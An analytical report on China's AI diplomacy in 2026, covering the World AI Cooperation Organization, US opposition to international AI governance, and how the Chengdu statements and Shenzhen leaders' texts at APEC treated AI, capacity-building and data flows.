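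The agreement gives some support to the concern about exports. China would be the largest supplier in most areas of AI on a platform that matches supply and demand among these members. Training could also help Chinese exports, because people tend to keep using the systems they learned on. China plans about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres in groupings such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service goes further, describing access to Chinese AI as a tool for long-term influence. The service is not a neutral observer, since Russia is a founding member.

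There is also a dispute about values. Chatham House argues that Xi's principle that AI must always remain under human control effectively means, in China, control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The principle itself sounds like one nearly everyone could share, and a country could accept it without accepting China's arrangement, but the argument is a good reason to ask what members mean when they endorse it.

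Researchers disagree about how much influence China will gain. In a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, one contributor calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" but warns against dismissing it, partly because one founding member, Serbia, is European. Another suggests it may be a mistake to see the organization mainly as a norm-setting body. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* also found academics divided.

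China replies that it is answering a demand from the Global South. Guo said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building there, so that all countries could share in AI's benefits. This doesn't really refute the critics, because a training programme can help the people who take it and also benefit Chinese companies. A government with few alternatives may consider that a fair exchange.

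### The American objection

The United States objects to international bodies regulating AI, whoever runs them. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, set out this position at the UN Security Council and dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from CSIS, another American think tank, interprets his remarks as a sign that Washington wants to minimize the role of international bodies. It notes that the administration's AI Action Plan also aims to counter Chinese influence in those bodies.

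These two goals are hard to combine because a government has less say in an institution it stays away from. Basu, quoted in India's World, says Washington is "rapidly retreating" from international efforts to set norms for AI. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He called for a global framework based on consensus and opposed stretching national security too far, which is China's usual complaint about export controls.

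The United States has been building its own coalition. About two dozen countries have joined Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft warned that they would lose their place in the US-led coalition if they also joined China's framework, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026). Kazakhstan had already joined both.

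Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China did not want to form camps on AI. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports that he said each country had the right to choose partners to suit its conditions and needs. He also called for respect for "digital sovereignty", a state's right to control the technology and data within its borders. This position appeals to governments that want to buy from both sides, and China gives up little by taking it, since its organization does not require members to leave Pax Silica.

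APEC has members on both sides of the rivalry. Japan, South Korea and Australia are in Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei have signed China's agreement. In Shenzhen, China would need all of them, and the United States, to accept the same text.

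## How did AI feature in China's year as APEC host, and what did members adopt?

In 2026 APEC's ministers and officials agreed on texts that explicitly addressed AI. The leaders were vaguer when they met in Shenzhen in November. The innovation passages of their declaration, and a separate statement on technology and jobs, refer to "digital and emerging technologies" and name AI only when mentioning the APEC AI Initiative, the programme from Gyeongju.

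### The first half of the year

China opened its host year with a meeting of senior officials in Shenzhen in December 2025. It proposed the theme "Building an Asia-Pacific Community to Prosper Together" and the priorities of openness, innovation and cooperation, as China Daily's *China proposes theme, priorities for 2026 APEC 'China Year'* (2025) reported. AI came under innovation. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, also called for capacity-building in fields from food security to public health, so that "no member or community is left behind", according to APEC.

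Guo Jiakun of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced further rounds of officials' meetings in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Dalian. China Daily (2025) reported that about ten ministerial or high-level meetings would start in May, including one on the digital economy.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout of the May meeting, *Second APEC Senior Officials' Meeting Held in Shanghai* (2026), doesn't mention AI. It reports that Ma wanted the leaders' declaration to rest on four pillars: trade, connectivity, innovation and development.

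Delegates in Shanghai did discuss AI, though. Tan Khee Giap, from Singapore, suggested that China "should treat AI as a public good" and create a platform for it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Delegates call for AI cooperation, trade resilience at APEC Senior Officials' Meeting* (2026). Some newspapers had attributed almost the same idea to Xi after the Gyeongju summit. Tan offered it as advice to China, so he presumably didn't think it was Chinese policy yet.

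### Two statements in two days

Members did most of their work on AI in July in Chengdu, in southwest China. More than 500 representatives came for APEC Digital Week, which ran from 16 to 29 July. Two of its meetings issued texts on consecutive days, and the texts are easy to confuse.

The Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting adopted the Chengdu Statement on 23 July. The statement encourages APEC members to bring digital technology and AI into manufacturing, agriculture and services, and to support small firms with affordable tools that are easy to deploy, according to Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026). Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, chaired the meeting and said it had stressed faster development of communication and computing infrastructure, according to Beijing Review's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu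 Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). The article calls the statement an "action framework" for the coming years, which overstates the reported provisions because they only encourage action and include no targets or sums of money.

The APEC High-Level Forum on AI met the next day and issued its own Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region. Government officials from China, Brunei, Thailand, Singapore, the United States and Malaysia took part, along with company executives, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The statement is nevertheless written on behalf of "APEC member economies" in general.

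The forum's English theme, "Promoting AI Development for Good and for All", repeats wording from the official English version of Xi's Rio speech. The Chinese theme, 促进人工智能普惠包容发展, translates more closely as "promoting broadly beneficial and inclusive development of AI". 光明网's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026) ("The APEC AI forum's statement on advancing AI in the region") contains the full statement in both languages.

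### Open source, capacity-building and safety in the forum's statement

The forum's statement encourages members to support open-source "models and projects that employ strong security assurance" during development and deployment, while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. This partly meets Xi's Gyeongju request for more cooperation on open-source technologies. But a government that distrusts Chinese models could easily cite these conditions to keep them out.

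Some members already have a practical interest in the question. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for Southeast Asian languages, and built its flagship model on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. SEA-LION also powers a chatbot on a learning platform that the ASEAN Foundation in Jakarta runs with support from Google's charitable arm. Xinhua pointed out in its report from Chengdu that a learner in Bangkok may therefore be using technology from several countries.

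The wording on capacity-building is more supportive but less precise. Members "welcome" it, along with knowledge sharing, and promote accessible AI training for all parts of society. They promise to keep helping every APEC economy take part in "the AI-driven economy", but do not say who will pay for that help.

China's own offer is 5,000 training places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, inside and outside APEC. That could be useful for training officials, but it's tiny for training workforces. Thailand's digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, had asked in Chengdu for AI capacity-building to reach more people.

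Safety is harder to assess because the English text promotes "secure development and deployment", while the Chinese uses 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Xi used the same word in Gyeongju. The details mostly concern security and reliability. Members are to exchange good practice on trusted and resilient AI infrastructure and to consider policies that address risks. The statement doesn't require anyone to test a model before release or report an accident. It also leaves out human control of AI, a principle of China's 2023 initiative.

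The firmest promise members made in the statement is procedural, to hold policy dialogues on AI during plenary meetings of APEC's Digital Economy Steering Group, a body of officials. This closely resembles the dialogue on AI that Xi described in Lima in 2024.

Other parts of the agreed text suited Washington at least as well as Beijing. Members commended "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" to AI and called cross-border data flows "critical to AI development". China also wants easier data flows, and at the forum it announced plans for a centre in Qianhai, a district of Shenzhen, to promote APEC cooperation on them. Wei Wei, an official at China's industry ministry, went further than the text by offering to work with other members on technical standards, risk monitoring and emergency response.

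### What China wanted from the leaders

By August China was aiming for a leaders' text on AI. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told senior officials in Dalian on 27 August that "outcome documents on AI and the digital economy will be drafted", building on the results from Chengdu (Ma, 2026, *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the Opening Session*). He said China would also circulate a first draft of the leaders' declaration in late September. APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026) also lists AI among the subjects on which China had proposed outcomes.

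The APEC Business Advisory Council, which represents companies in the region, made a similar but milder request in Dalian. It called for "responsible, innovation-friendly approaches" to AI that would bring more small businesses and developing economies into the digital economy.

A few days before the summit, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China hoped for practical results in trade, connectivity, the digital economy and AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026).

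On 16 November, APEC gave a more detailed account of the officials' discussions. China's proposed text would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and call for safe and trusted development and action on digital divides. EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) summarized the account and noted that the text was still a proposal.

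Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials, was more upbeat the next day. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), which used a Reuters story, reported that he told a press conference members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and had discussed "safe deployment and responsible application". He said they had also talked for the first time about the role of data in AI's growth. Chen didn't say what the consensus was. His phrase about deployment and application closely matches two headings in the July statement, so he may have been describing agreement that members had already reached in Chengdu.

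Chen also said AI should benefit all humanity and not belong to particular countries or groups, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) in *APEC深圳峰會成果文件磋商啟動 中方強調AI應普惠全人類* (2026) ("Talks on outcome documents begin for APEC Shenzhen summit; China stresses AI should benefit all humanity"). This resembles Xi's warning in Rio about AI becoming a game of the rich, but does not mention wealth.

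On 16 November, two days before the leaders' meeting began, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from accessing advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries.

### What Xi said in Shenzhen

In Shenzhen, as in Lima, Xi presented AI mainly as a source of growth. In a speech to business leaders on 18 November, he praised APEC's members for producing large AI models "in large numbers" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*). He called for deeper cooperation on AI and the digital economy to turn strengths in innovation into growth. He also promoted China to investors as a "super-sized innovation testing ground", citing farm robots, self-driving vehicles and drone deliveries.

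The following day he chaired the leaders' meeting and returned to the four pillars that Ma had set out in May. The third was innovation. Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, described the digital economy and AI as "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He then asked members to:

- strengthen digital infrastructure
- improve data governance and make data flows across borders efficient, convenient and secure
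- build an open ecosystem for innovation
- "encourage the broad application of AI"
- use innovation to transform and upgrade industries.

This passage is about using AI, and the only governance it covers is data governance. In Gyeongju, by contrast, Xi had used his passage on digital technology to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Xinhua's *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (2026), the agency's main report on the leaders' meeting, has the same emphasis. It mentions AI once, in the line on broad application, and its summary of Xi's closing remarks is about development and carrying out the consensus. The report is not a transcript, and the Rio readout shows how much a Chinese summary can leave out.

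Xi also repeated his Lima appeal for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory" environment, this time for scientific and technological cooperation. He named no country, but he was speaking three days after the new American chip rules, and most of his audience would probably have understood that he meant the United States.

### Money and new institutions

Xi pledged $20 million for practical cooperation in APEC, about four times the forum's yearly central funding. The money is for APEC's work in general, and Xinhua's report includes no figure for AI's share.

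He also announced a research centre in Shenzhen on the idea of an Asia-Pacific community, and cooperation institutions for digital technology, cross-border data flow, clean energy and small businesses. The ministry's list of results, 新华网's *中国担任2026年亚太经合组织东道主成果清单* (2026) ("List of outcomes of China's year as APEC host"), names these institutions, including a China–APEC centre for digital technology and a regional centre to help small firms develop with AI. It also includes a Chinese centre for cooperation on data flows, which is probably the one planned for Qianhai.

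The list includes these institutions among the results of the host year, although Xi had spoken of establishing them in the future. It doesn't give budgets, staff numbers or opening dates. The institutions' value to poorer members will depend on such details, and on whether, for example, a small firm in Peru can get help in Spanish or has to send someone to China.

Seven of the 75 results on the list have "artificial intelligence" in their titles. Three of these are the two Chengdu statements and the small-business centre. The other four are a digital trade dialogue and AI innovation initiative, a task force on AI and energy, policy recommendations on AI and energy for 2026–2030, and a document on AI and jobs. None of the four documents listed under the leaders' meeting has AI in its title.

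### What the leaders adopted

The leaders adopted their declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook, by consensus, so the United States accepted it too. Three paragraphs of the declaration deal with innovation. The leaders supported "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" and the use of new technologies in every sector of the economy. They also encouraged governments to address data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies.

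The leaders repeated the Chengdu phrase about market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches. They want a "competitive, resilient and secure innovation ecosystem", and these paragraphs have no exact counterpart to Xi's "open ecosystem for innovation". Export controls are compatible with all three of the leaders' adjectives but arguably not with "open".

Alongside the Outlook, the leaders endorsed the six-paragraph Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity (APEC, 2026), which is mostly about work. They promised to protect workers' rights, expand digital skills training and retraining, and help small firms adopt new technology. They also supported using such technology in health care, education and energy, the three fields APEC had mentioned in its account of China's proposal. The statement does not include the call for "safe and trusted" development.

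The table compares what China sought with the forum's statement and the leaders' texts (the Outlook's three innovation paragraphs and the technology statement).

| Subject | China's aims | AI forum in Chengdu | Leaders in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI by name | Leaders' documents on AI | Used throughout | Only in "APEC AI Initiative" |
| Open source | Deeper cooperation | Support, with strong security | Not mentioned |
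| Capacity-building | AI help for developing countries | Welcomed, with accessible AI training | Digital skills training and capacity-building for members |
| Safety | Safe deployment, responsible application | Secure development, responsible adoption | Responsible approaches, action against misuse |
| Divides | Narrow the AI divide between countries | All members take part in the AI economy | Narrow digital divides within society |
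| Rules | Shared rules and standards through a new organization | Members' own policies, plus dialogue | Voluntary exchange of good practices |

In the row on divides, China and the Outlook use the term in considerably different senses. China's "AI divide" is between countries, which implies that the richer ones should help. The Outlook refers to divides between social groups and between urban and rural areas, which a government can work on at home without giving anything to a poorer country.

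Data was the area where Xi came closest to getting what he asked for. The leaders promised to keep cooperating on cross-border data flows, as he had requested, and paired this with data protection and privacy. They also recognized the "vital role of data", though in powering "digital transformation" rather than AI.

The technology statement has a modest follow-up mechanism. APEC's human resources working group, which deals with jobs and training, will lead the work, and the senior officials' annual report will cover its progress, so outsiders can check whether anything happens. But AI policy itself stays with the digital economy group and its dialogues.

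### Wang Yi's account of the technology statement

At a press conference after the meeting, Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the result differently from the leaders' text. He said the technology statement would help align cooperation on "AI and other new technologies" to promote employment, public services and digital infrastructure. Xinhua's *APEC Shenzhen meeting new peak in Asia-Pacific economic cooperation* (2026) reports that he also praised China's part in getting the statement endorsed.

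The leaders' statement is about technology and work, and it mentions AI only in the name of an earlier programme. Wang's description is defensible, because AI is an emerging technology and the aims he listed are in the text, but someone who heard only him would expect a statement about AI.

The Chinese version, 新华网's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026) ("Focus on APEC: APEC statement on emerging technologies promoting employment and prosperity in the Asia-Pacific region"), also mentions AI only in the initiative's name, so translation doesn't account for the difference. The Chinese is firmer than the English about an Asia-Pacific community, which the leaders will strive to build by 2040. In the English version, they speak only of "contributing to" one, and the opening paragraph gives no deadline apart from the year in the title of APEC's long-term vision.

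Xinhua's account of the press conference gives no reason why the "outcome documents on AI" that Ma had promised in August became a statement on digital and emerging technologies. US objections to international AI bodies could explain the change, but that is a guess. American officials took part in the July forum, whose statement uses the term AI in nearly every paragraph, so Washington had evidently accepted the term itself.
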